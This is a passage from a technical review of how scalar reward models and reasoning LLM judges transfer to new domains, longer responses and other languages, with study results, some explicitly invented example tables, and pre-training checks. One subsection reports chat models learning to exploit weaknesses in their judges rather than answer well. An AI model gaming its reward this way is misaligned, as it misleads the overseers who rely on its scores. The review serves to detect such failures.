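The same study also tested the judge after removing summarisation from the response-writing stage. The researchers trained several versions of the judge on the same 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries. Accuracy was 56.5% without the response-writing stage, and 67.4% when that stage used data with everything related to summarisation filtered out. It was 71.6% with general data that included some summaries, and 74.7% with summaries alone. Unlabelled text therefore improved accuracy substantially even when it was unrelated to the task,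 and more when it came from the same domain.

Labels from the new domain may matter more than the type of judge. GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy with 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000.

### Four kinds of verifier in 14 fields

The largest controlled comparison across subjects is by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained four kinds of verifier on solutions to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 fields, and had each choose the best of many solutions to a question. A scalar scorer and a reasoning judge each assessed the whole solution. A step scorer rated each step, and the lowest rating became the solution's score. The fourth verifier was a critic.

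In a preliminary test on maths alone, the step scorer beat the scalar scorer, and the two verifiers that reason, the critic and the reasoning judge, beat both. Across the 14 fields, the step scorer no longer beat the scalar scorer, and the critic did worse than all the others. The reasoning judge did best overall, with no clear weakness in any field, and this held for three base models.

All 14 fields were in the training data, so these results don't test transfer. Lee and colleagues also tried the same verifiers on three other exams: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law). On GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning judge again did best. On MedQA and LEXam, both reasoning verifiers clearly beat both non-reasoning ones. But these are still new exams in familiar fields, since MMLU-Pro has sections on health, law and the natural sciences.

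In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained and tested verifiers within a single field, then compared them with the versions trained on all 14. Without the other 13 fields, the scalar and step scorers did much worse, while the two verifiers that reason did only slightly worse, or sometimes better. Lee and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges need less data. The result also shows that scalar scorers can transfer what they learn, since training on pairs about history or chemistry must have improved their verdicts on other subjects.

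The critic's failure suggests that more detailed reasoning doesn't necessarily transfer better. A critic that must approve every step has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution. If it wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps, independently, it will reject 14% of correct five-step solutions and 46% of correct twenty-step ones (1 − 0.97²⁰). Lee and colleagues prove that when a score is the product of step scores, the squared error of its logarithm grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, provided that errors in neighbouring steps don't largely cancel out. For a verdict on the whole solution, the error has a limit that doesn't depend on length.

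A critic that stops at the first error also marks as wrong solutions that contain a mistake but later correct it. Such solutions made up about 15% of the cases in a maths test set with human labels on each step.

The critic's training data also hurt its performance. The researchers kept a training rationale only if all its verdicts matched the labels. A critic seldom got every step right in a long solution, so this filter removed many long solutions from the training data, while the test contained plenty. The critic tended to do worse in fields where this mismatch between training and test data was larger (r = −0.63).

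This study had no direct judge, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the format and how much from the reasoning. The reasoning judge's score was also an average over ten rationales, and it took 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as the scalar scorer. QwQ-32B, a separate model, wrote all the training rationales, and the judge still did well on the new exams. Borrowed rationales are apparently not always harmful, perhaps because the judges started from models that already reasoned at length.

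### Near domains and distant ones

Step scorers trained on maths transfer better to some subjects than to others. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that they did about as well on code as scorers trained on code. *VersaPRM*, which introduced the multi-field training data that Lee and colleagues adapted, found that existing step scorers, mostly trained on maths, did poorly in other domains. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the decline was small in physics and chemistry but large in psychology and history. Training on machine-written examples from many fields reversed much of the decline.

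The survey also collects results from *Generative Verifiers*, by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, and from a study by Khalifa and others. Both studies compared scalar and reasoning verifiers built on the same base model. The figures are the percentage of problems a system solved when the verifier chose among its solutions or guided its search. Liu and colleagues read many of these figures off charts.

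| Study | Test | Like the training data? | Scalar | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Algorithmic puzzles | Yes | 37.0 | 45.3 |
| Zhang | GSM8K (school maths) | Yes | 91.0 | 93.4 |
| Zhang | MATH500 (competition maths) | No | 39.0 | 44.6 |
| Zhang | MMLU (many subjects) | No | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Khalifa | MATH500 | Yes | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Khalifa | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Yes | 30.0 | 33.0 |
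| Khalifa | MATH500, guided search | Yes | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Khalifa | GPQA physics | No | 64.0 | 73.0 |
| Khalifa | LiveCodeBench (programming) | No | 62.0 | 66.0 |

The verifier that reasons scores higher in every row, though the AIME gain is a single problem out of 30. Its average lead is 4.7 points on familiar tests and 5.4 on unfamiliar ones. These results suggest that reasoning helps to check solutions on both kinds of test, which matches the findings for maths and code in earlier sections. If reasoning helped mainly with unfamiliar material, the lead on unfamiliar tests should be much larger than the lead on familiar ones.

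### Newer models

In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3 4B. The training data covered general chat, maths, science, code, safety and misleading pairs. To make shortcuts less useful, they discarded the 40% of examples that a small model could predict most easily from surface features. They also built two hybrids, in which the model writes a rationale about all the responses and a scalar layer then uses it to produce the scores.

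The first column below gives agreement with the correct ranking on familiar data, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The other columns give accuracy in percent. PPE Correctness is the part of the test set from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that has checkable answers.

| Judge | Familiar data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench Math | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar scorer | 0.673 | 75.7 | 71.1 | 65.8 |
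| Reasoning judge, untrained | 0.497 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 67.2 |
| Reasoning judge | 0.588 | 81.3 | 90.9 | 64.0 |
| Hybrid, each part trained for its own goal | 0.706 | 81.7 | 89.1 | 71.9 |
| Hybrid, rationale trained to help the scalar layer | 0.712 | 82.8 | 90.9 | 72.1 |

On RM-Bench, the reasoning judge beats the scalar scorer by 5.6 points, though the scalar scorer is again better on familiar data. Almost all of that lead comes from maths, where the reasoning judge is ahead by 20 points. It is ahead by 3 points on chat and 1 on code, and behind on safety. Maths made up about a third of the training data, so the large gain is again on new problems in a familiar subject.

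The result was the opposite on PPE Correctness, where the trained reasoning judge scored below the scalar scorer, and below its own untrained version in all five sections. The scalar scorer's lead was widest on precise instructions (64.1% to 52.3%) and short programs (59.5% to 50.0%).

The hybrids also reason, but their scores come from a scalar layer instead of a written number such as 7.5. This added about 8 points on PPE Correctness compared with the trained reasoning judge. The written scores probably lost information contained in the rationale, as in the earlier experiments on narrow scores. Compared with the plain scalar scorer, the better hybrid gained 7.1 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 on PPE Correctness. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning itself improves transfer, because the generative output format can't explain the gains. It isn't conclusive, because the hybrids read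 all the responses together while the scalar scorer read them separately, each result comes from a single training run, and the plain scorer still beat both hybrids on precise instructions.

Two other studies repeat parts of the pattern. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a scalar scorer and a reasoning judge from the same 3B model on the same data, and the reasoning judge ranked responses much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. *RM-OPD* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a generative judge on three specialist domains at once, then tested it on chat, which was not one of them. On the comparisons in RM-Bench's Chat section where both responses have the same style, it scored 58.1%, against 59.4% for the untrained model. The difference is only about five comparisons, but it agrees with what Mahan and colleagues found on chat and safety. Training a separate specialist for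 each domain and combining them into one judge gave 61.0%.

### Scalar scorers with better data

A scalar scorer can still be a reasonable choice for new domains, because data and base model often affect accuracy more than the type of reward model does. The 4B scalar scorer in the table above, trained on 43,000 carefully filtered examples, reached 75.7% on RM-Bench, 11 points above an 8B scalar scorer from Skywork (64.7%). Lee and colleagues list published scores of 70.2% for RM-R1-7B, a reasoning judge, and 76.1% for its 14B version.

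*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) includes that Skywork scorer among its baselines. The scorer was trained on only 44,000 pairs, but it had the highest score of any open-source model on one of the benchmarks, ahead of several judges that reason.

*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow many different preferences, and the best scalar scorers lead. On chat, the top scalar scorer picked the preferred response in 73.1% of pairs, compared with 70.9% for a generative verifier. The gap was wider on writing, where the generative verifier scored 62.4%. These are public models with different training, so the result is more useful for choosing among available models than for measuring the effect of reasoning.

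Whether reasoning improves transfer may also depend on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) chose its benchmarks by release date to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. Scalar scorers were ahead at 7 and 8 billion parameters, but they gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative judges improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Most matched studies use small models, so their findings may understate how well large reasoning judges transfer.

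### Hold out a whole domain

To measure transfer, a team should hold out whole subjects rather than split its pairs at random. If it has pairs on customer support, code, finance and law, it should train on three subjects, test on the fourth, and repeat until each has been held out. A random split puts all four subjects in both the training set and the test set, so a judge that has learned a separate shortcut for each subject will score very well.

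Four judges belong in the test, all built on the same base model: a scalar scorer, a direct judge and a reasoning judge trained on the same pairs, and the reasoning judge without training. With four subjects, the three trained judges take 12 training runs. A team that can't afford this can leave out only the subject that least resembles the rest. Here is an invented set of results, in percent:

| Judge | Random held-out pairs | Subject missing from training |
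|---|---|---|
| Scalar scorer | 84 | 68 |
| Direct judge | 83 | 73 |
| Reasoning judge | 82 | 78 |
| Reasoning judge, untrained | 73 | 75 |

The scalar scorer does better on the random split, but the reasoning judge leads by 10 points on the domain split. Comparison with the direct judge shows that half of this lead comes from the format. Teams are most likely to leave out the last row, which shows here that training on other subjects added only 3 points on the new subject. In several of the studies above, that row would have shown a loss.

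If the same model wrote the responses for all four subjects, or the same annotators labelled them, a judge can carry a shortcut from one subject to the next. Changing the subject is then not enough to test transfer, so at least one test subject should have responses and labels from a different source. The team should also remove prompts that appear in more than one group.

Each held-out subject is only one example of transfer, even if it contains thousands of pairs. If a reasoning judge wins in all five held-out subjects, that is modest evidence that it would win in a sixth, because if two judges were equally good, one of them would still win all five about one time in 16. Winning three of five is hardly evidence at all, however small the margin of error within each subject.

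Once the real domain is known, even unlabelled prompts from it are useful. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, argue that fixed test sets cover too little to assess generalisation. They search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the cases on which two reward models disagree most, and collect labels only for those. A team can do the same with its two best candidates and have experts in the new domain label the cases. The labels will show which candidate is better where the two disagree, but not how accurate either is overall, because the easy cases are missing. To measure overall accuracy, the team also needs a random sample from the new domain.

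## Transfer to longer responses, other languages and use as a training reward

Even on a familiar subject, a judge may have to handle longer responses or another language. In the tests so far, scalar scorers did better with longer responses, and generative judges did better with new languages. A judge may also be used to supply the reward that trains another model, and a judge that ranks responses well does not necessarily supply a good reward.

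### Errors planted in long responses

Huang and colleagues, who built Long-form RewardBench, also tested how response length affects a judge. They took 100 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made two copies of each response, inserting a false or harmful passage into one and a true or harmless counterpart at the same place in the other.

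The test has 7,200 pairs, which fits a design with one possible error position per thousand tokens:

100 instructions × (1 + 2 + … + 8) positions × 2 kinds of error = 7,200

If so, each combination of length, position and kind of error has 100 pairs, so its accuracy has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

The researchers tested one model of each type. Length made little difference to Skywork's 8B scalar scorer, though the scorer caught more errors near the end of a response. GPT-4o did fairly well at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally got worse as responses grew, and it missed more errors in the middle than at either end. The researchers report accuracy as heat maps, which show these trends but not their exact size. If GPT-4o read both responses together, as it did in the main benchmark, it had to read 16,000 tokens at once for the longest pairs, while the scorer never read more than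 about 8,000.

In a second experiment, the researchers divided 30,000 training pairs into four groups by length and trained scalar scorers and generative judges on each group. The scalar scorers did about equally well on Long-form RewardBench whichever group they trained on. The generative judges tended to do better after training on longer responses, so their training data should include responses as long as those they will judge.

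Neither experiment compared the same judge with and without a rationale, and GPT-4o is not trained to reason at length, so the results are about scalar and generative models and don't measure the effect of reasoning. A rationale might help a judge by listing the claims to check, or hurt by adding thousands of tokens to an input that is already too long.

Long prompts cause a similar problem. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four generative judges on pairs of responses where the right choice depends on material supplied with the question. Most did well with less than 1,000 tokens of material. At 4,000 tokens all four scored below 50%, the score for guessing, and none consistently beat guessing at longer lengths, up to 128,000 tokens. Some outputs ignored the required format or the supplied material, and in others the explanation contradicted the verdict. Training on long examples,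 and on explanations that matched their verdicts, raised Qwen3-8B's average on the full benchmark from 31.3% to 43.9%, where guessing would score 37.5%.

### Other languages

For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) machine-translated RewardBench into 23 languages and removed items that had translated badly. Jayarao and colleagues ran Qwen3 4B on a random 20% of this set with thinking off and on. The last column gives the gains they found in English.

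| Section | Direct | Reasoning | Gain | Gain in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.95 | 93.85 | −0.10 | +0.98 |
| Chat Hard | 56.47 | 67.34 | +10.87 | +18.69 |
| Safety | 78.58 | 83.01 | +4.43 | +3.51 |
| Reasoning | 73.29 | 93.61 | +20.32 | +19.02 |
| Average | 75.57 | 84.45 | +8.88 | +10.55 |

Reasoning helped in the same sections as in English, and it raised the average in all 23 languages. The gain ranged from 4.8 points in simplified Chinese to 13.1 in Persian. Because traditional Chinese gained 10.3, much of the variation between languages is probably noise.

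These figures support Jayarao and colleagues' conclusion that the benefits of reasoning extend beyond English. But when the language changed, the reasoning judge's accuracy fell by 5.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the direct judge. Most of the extra loss came from Chat Hard, where the reasoning judge's accuracy fell by 11 points.

Jayarao and colleagues did not test a scalar scorer. Gureja and colleagues tested 25 reward models and found that generative judges lost an average of 3% when they moved from English to the other languages, while scalar scorers lost more than 8%. Many of the generative judges were much larger, which may explain some of the difference. But the generative judge also varied less across languages in a comparison of two models of similar size. Gemma 2 9B, a generative judge, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a scalar scorer, both averaged about 76%, but Gemma's accuracy ranged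 from 74.3% to 77.8%, while the scorer's ranged from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish.

A reasoning judge can also write its rationale in a different language from the responses. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 72 languages and found that English was still the best language for reasoning, although training narrowed the gap. A team judging Thai responses therefore has reason to try English rationales as well as Thai ones.

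### Changes that should not matter

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models, mostly scalar scorers, on pairs from RM-Bench. They made ten kinds of change, such as adding typos to the prompt, replacing words in the responses with synonyms, or translating the responses. For each pair, they measured how far the change lowered the model's confidence in the right response. The effect size is

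effect size = average drop in confidence / standard deviation of the drops

If a change had no systematic effect, a drop in confidence would be as likely as a rise of the same size. The researchers therefore flipped the signs of the drops at random many times and counted how often the result was as large as the real one. This test can detect a weakness before any verdict changes.

On chat pairs, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models. Synonyms did so for 20 models and typos for 11. The effect of translation was between 0.14 and 0.24 for the three generative judges and above 0.4 for most of the scalar scorers it affected. Three scalar scorers showed no significant loss. Confidence was steadier on maths and code, perhaps partly because a scorer that barely separates right solutions from wrong ones has low confidence to begin with. The study did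 not test whether reasoning makes a judge steadier.

The researchers then used each of ten reward models to train two chat models, one on ordinary data and one on data with these changes. The more sensitive the reward model, the worse the second chat model did against the first (rank correlation −0.881). The ten came from the two ends of the sensitivity scale, which tends to exaggerate a correlation.

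### Why a good ranking can make a poor reward

In *RRC*, reasoning judges ranked responses much better than scalar scorers trained on the same data, but this advantage largely disappeared when Wang and colleagues used both types to train a chat model.

They trained the chat model with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

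The optimiser makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The rewards therefore need to be on one scale and reflect how much better one response is than another. A scalar scorer produces such numbers directly, but a pairwise judge produces only a verdict. The usual workaround is to compare each sample with a single reference response and use the probability the judge gives to the letter for "the sample wins" as the reward. When the judge writes a rationale first, that probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1.

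Suppose a model samples four responses, and the reference response has a quality of 5 on an invented scale:

| Response | Quality | Verdict probability | Advantage | Wins against the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.99 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.34 |
| B | 7 | 0.99 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| C | 6 | 0.99 | +0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | 2 | 0.01 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

When verdict probabilities are the rewards, training encourages A, B and C equally, even though A is by far the best. If D had also beaten the reference, all four rewards would be about 0.99. GRPO would then divide tiny, probably meaningless differences by an equally tiny standard deviation, so they would affect training as much as real differences in quality.

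Wang and colleagues replaced the probability with a count of wins, either against the other samples or against eight fixed responses from an earlier version of the model. The table shows the trained model's scores on two chatbot benchmarks when it reasoned before responding. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates in percent, and WildBench scores are out of 100.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B reward model | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | WildBench, 3B | WildBench, 8B |
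|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| Verdict probability, with reasoning | 31.4 | 35.8 | 50.2 | 48.3 |
| Verdict probability, without reasoning | 32.4 | 35.1 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Wins against other samples | 36.4 | 38.7 | 55.6 | 56.6 |
| Wins against fixed responses | 35.8 | 39.4 | 56.8 | 58.1 |

Measured by wins, the generative judge scored 5 to 8 points higher than the scalar scorer. Language models graded these benchmarks, so the results don't show whether people would notice the improvement.

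Win counts also reflect the size of the gap between two responses, as Wang and colleagues argue, but only partly. In the example, C beats D by four points and B beats C by one, yet each gap adds one win.

Win counts also require a lot of computation. For eight samples, comparing every pair takes 28 rationales per prompt, and comparing each sample with eight fixed responses takes 64. Taking eight votes on each comparison with the fixed responses raises this to 512 and adds about 2 points on AlpacaEval 2.

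Scoring each response separately takes less compute, but the scores often tie. On Long-form RewardBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best response 73.6% of the time when it judged the candidates together and 40.8% when it scored them one by one. Using mean scores, as described earlier, breaks many of these ties.

### Estimating how an unfinished solution will turn out

Some training algorithms also use a value model, which estimates how likely a partly written solution is to end in the right answer. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, compared scalar value models with ones that reason before giving an estimate. These are their mean squared errors, where lower is better:

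| | DeepScaleR (maths) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | None | Mild | Moderate | High |
| Scalar value model | 0.0666 | 0.1311 | 0.0524 | 0.0583 |
| Reasoning value model | 0.0531 | 0.0796 | 0.0249 | 0.0300 |
| Reduction in error | 20.3% | 39.3% | 52.5% | 48.5% |

The relative advantage of reasoning was larger on all three unfamiliar sets, though it didn't grow consistently as the sets became less familiar. The largest absolute improvement was on MATH500, the least unfamiliar of the three. Training with the reasoning value model raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks to 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for the scalar model, but used about 2.1 times as much computation per training step.

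These models predict whether a particular model will succeed, not which response someone would prefer. The results fit the evidence that reasoning helps to check maths, but we can learn little from them about judging chat or writing.

### When agreement fails to predict the result of training

The most direct test of reasoning judges in training comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then used these judges to train chat models. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the chat models on new prompts. Agreement is out of 100.

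| Judge used in training | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Did the gains hold up under GPT-OSS-120B? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | No |
| Direct, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | No |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Yes |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Yes |

Agreement did not predict which judges would work as training rewards. The direct judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the chat models still learned to raise its scores without improving according to GPT-OSS-120B's evaluations. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite outcomes.

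The reasoning judges' apparent success was also misleading. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of the chat models and found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges instead of answering well. GPT-OSS-120B shared these weaknesses, and so did GPT-4.1, which graded the same chat model highly on a separate benchmark. Scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, so a short trial could have missed the problem.

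### Checks before training

After a judge passes a benchmark, the team should test it on responses from the model it will train. They can sample eight responses to each of a few hundred real prompts and calculate the rewards exactly as the training code will. If the eight rewards are almost identical for many prompts, they provide little training signal. People should also rank the responses to about 50 of the prompts, to check whether better responses get higher rewards. This test may be harder than the benchmark, because responses from one model are often closer in quality than benchmark pairs.

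The team should then vary details that should not affect the rewards, such as formatting, synonyms and typos, and measure how much the rewards change. It should also insert errors at the start, middle and end of the longest responses it expects, and repeat the tests in every language its users write in.

A team can use best-of-N selection to look for weaknesses in a judge that training could exploit, without training a model. The team takes the response the judge scores highest out of 4, then 16, then 64, and asks people to compare the winners without seeing the scores. If the scores keep rising but people stop preferring the new winners, further training against that judge will probably make the model worse.

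The last check is a pilot run long enough for late changes to appear. A judge from another model family should grade the outputs, but people also need to read a random sample at regular intervals, because two judges can share a weakness. The pilot also shows how much compute and time the judge adds to training. Liu and colleagues used as many GPUs to run their reasoning judges as to train the chat model, and pairwise judging made training take about six times as long.

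The team should also track qualities that the judge can't see. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model trained against a judge that saw its answers but not its hidden reasoning. The length of that reasoning drifted. Rewarding the model for staying near a target length still shortened its reasoning by 60% and lowered its score on AIME, a maths competition, by more than 25 points. The paper recommends penalising the model only when its reasoning length falls outside an acceptable range.

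Adding rewards from automatic checkers did not solve the problem. The training code discarded groups in which every response passed or every response failed, because such groups give no basis for comparison. This removed 35% to 49% of the checker's groups and none of the judge's. If a team planned an equal mix of checker and judge groups and didn't replace the discarded ones, the checker would supply only 34% to 39% of the remaining groups. The team should therefore measure the mix after filtering.

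## Choosing when and how a judge should reason, case by case

Reasoning corrects some verdicts and makes others wrong, so a judge can be more accurate if it reasons only on the types of cases where the corrections outnumber the new errors. A developer can select those cases with a fixed rule that takes minutes to write, or with a trained router that may need tens of thousands of labelled pairs.

### A fixed rule by task type

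The earlier invented example had 400 maths pairs (110 corrected, 10 spoiled) and 600 chat pairs (20 corrected, 40 spoiled). Here we also assume that the direct judge gets 750 of the 1,000 pairs right.

| Rule | Pairs with reasoning | Right verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 0 | 750 | 75% |
| Reason on a random 40% | 400 | about 782 | 78% |
| Always reason | 1,000 | 750 + 130 − 50 = 830 | 83% |
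| Reason on maths only | 400 | 750 + 110 − 10 = 850 | 85% |

The maths-only rule is the most accurate of the four and needs fewer than half as many rationales as constant reasoning. If the mix of tasks changed so that chat made up 90% of the pairs, the rule would still raise accuracy by 2.5 points, whereas constant reasoning would lower it.

A maths tutor or a coding tool already knows which kind of task it has. A general chatbot has to sort its prompts first, and the sorter will make mistakes. If it mislabels a share m of each type at random, the number of verdicts gained is

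gain = 100 × (1 − m) − 20 × m

With 10% of pairs mislabelled, the gain is 88 verdicts and accuracy is 83.8%. With one in six mislabelled, the rule does no better than always reasoning. Sending a maths pair to the direct judge loses 0.25 of a right verdict on average, compared with 0.03 for sending a chat pair to the reasoning judge, so the sorter should treat prompts that are hard to classify as maths.

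### A different kind of reasoning for each task

A developer can change what the judge reasons about for each task instead of switching reasoning off for some tasks. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this when they trained the family of judges whose writing scores varied widely in the section on creative writing. They prompt the judge to first label each pair "Reasoning" or "Chat". For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem and compares both responses with its own solution. For chat, which here includes safety, it writes and justifies a weighted rubric, then applies it to both responses.

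The researchers added the parts of this method one at a time to Qwen2.5 32B. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, in percent:

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| The same, plus rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| The same, plus task labels | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
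| Full method, which imitates rationales first | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The task labels added only 0.7 points on average, though Chen and colleagues call them indispensable. Most of that gain came from the Reasoning section, where the judge now solved the problem before judging. Reinforcement learning alone added 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. On ordinary Chat, no trained version scored higher than the original model.

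The same study gives a reason not to limit reasoning to maths and code. The researchers trained the 32B model on about 9,000 pairs, once to output only the verdict and once to write a rationale first. The rationale added 0.2 points on RewardBench and 1.5 on RM-Bench, but 5.1 on RMB, a benchmark of 49 real-world scenarios that mostly concern helpfulness. A team with similar requests should measure how reasoning affects accuracy on them before writing a rule that turns it off.

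Two labels are also too few for some questions. The prompt lists tasks that need "domain knowledge" under Reasoning and "factual conversation" under Chat, so a factual question could fit either label. In one published example, the user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge classified the question as Chat, so it never answered the question itself. It gave accuracy the largest weight in its rubric, 40%, and chose the response labelled better. But one of its reasons was that vision loss is not typical of the disease, although it is a recognised complication. A third branch for factual questions, using the claim-by-claim check described earlier, might prevent such errors.

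*Beyond Length Scaling* tests more directly whether the style of reasoning should match the task. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on two styles of critique. To make a many-angled critique, they sampled several critiques of the same pair and merged their criteria. To make a step-by-step critique, they had a model solve the task first, then judge a few criteria in the light of that solution. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, divided into pairs about preference and pairs about correctness:

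| Style of critique | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Many-angled | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Step-by-step | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Matched to the task | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After imitation training, each style did worse than unstructured critiques on the task it didn't suit. With reinforcement learning, the step-by-step judge caught up with the many-angled one on preference, but the many-angled judge stayed 6 points behind on correctness. Step-by-step is therefore the better choice for a team that wants only one style, since it then trails the version that matches style to task by at most 1.6 points.

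The matched judge receives no task label when it runs. It used the intended style 73% of the time after imitation training and 95% after reinforcement learning, even though the reward depended only on correct verdicts. The paper warns that this specialisation could make the judge rigid on tasks that need both styles, such as judging a research report that should be accurate and well written.

A judge can also choose its criteria for each pair of responses. In *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the judge picks an average of 2.5 criteria from a list of nine, notes possible problems, and then rereads the responses with those problems in mind. Removing the second reading lowered the 14B judge's score on RMB by 3.7 points. Keeping the second reading but not choosing criteria lowered scores by up to 2.8 points across the tests. Accuracy peaked at two rounds and fell with a third and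 fourth.

### Reasoning only when the first verdict is close

The direct judge's confidence might separate easy maths pairs from hard ones, which a task label can't do. That confidence has to be measured before the judge writes a rationale, because almost every verdict looks certain afterwards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained Qwen3 models to give a direct verdict as the first token and to reason if the system then adds the word "tie". Two numbers decide whether it does:

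margin = |p("A") − p("B")|

sharpness = average of −log p over the 20 likeliest tokens other than A and B

The 8B judge reasons when the margin is below 0.642 and the sharpness is below 15.1. Each threshold is the average value among training pairs that the direct judge got right. If A and B share nearly all the probability, a margin below 0.642 means that the preferred letter has less than about 82%. Sharpness is low when the model gives noticeable probability to words that are not verdicts.

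| 8B judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Always reasons | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Reasons when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 |
| Tokens saved by the rule | 39% | 22% | 6% |

The rule keeps almost all the accuracy of reasoning on every case and saves about a fifth of the tokens on average. A simpler rule that uses only the margin saves between 29% and 58% of the tokens and raises or lowers accuracy by a point or less. Most teams could start with the margin alone.

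Wu and colleagues report that the rule sent 95.8% of the direct judge's correctable errors on to reasoning. A rule that always reasons would catch 100%, so it also matters how many right verdicts the rule protects from being spoiled by reasoning. Compared with constant reasoning, the rule missed 64 corrections but ended up only about 18 right verdicts behind over the three benchmarks, which means it must have protected about 46. Reasoning spoiled 860 right verdicts in total, so the rule still sent about 95% of those to reasoning. These counts are approximate because the paper gives two different totals for the correctable errors, 1,803 and 1,523.

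Low confidence shows that reasoning might change a verdict, but not that the change will be an improvement. The results for the 4B judge show where this matters:

| Section | Direct | Always reasons | Reasons when unsure | Share decided directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Math | 73.1 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 7% |
| RM-Bench Code | 61.8 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 1% |
| RM-Bench Safety | 92.1 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 83% |
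| RM-Bench Chat | 75.8 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 39% |
| JudgeBench Knowledge | 63.6 | 58.0 | 57.7 | 9% |

On maths and safety, the rule makes the same choice a sensible developer would have made by hand. On the knowledge questions, the 4B judge was unsure of 91% of the pairs and reasoned about them, but the direct judge was more accurate. This fits the earlier point that a judge can't reason its way to a fact it has not stored. However, the 8B judge did not lose accuracy on these questions, and the 4B judge's loss may be partly luck because there were only 154 of them.

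A direct judge can also fail in the opposite way, by being confident and wrong. The 8B judge gave 5,687 verdicts directly, and 214 of them were wrong. That error rate is low on a benchmark, but it could rise in training, which might favour responses that the direct judge confidently overrates. Those responses would never reach the reasoning stage. A developer can guard against this by making the judge reason about a few percent of the confident pairs, chosen at random, and counting how often the verdict changes.

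*CAMEL* (2026) describes a similar judge with a single threshold on the margin. The judge states a first verdict, and if the margin is too small, it writes a reflection and then a final verdict. Starting the reflection from a stated choice may make the judge more likely to defend that choice than starting from "tie" would.

### A trained router

A router is a small separate model that predicts, for each pair, whether reasoning is worth its cost. Zhang and colleagues followed their comparison of Qwen3's two modes by training one, which they call RACER. Its input is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and the two responses, and its output is the probability of choosing the reasoning mode. Training solves this problem:

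maximise the average accuracy of the chosen mode

subject to average cost ≤ C

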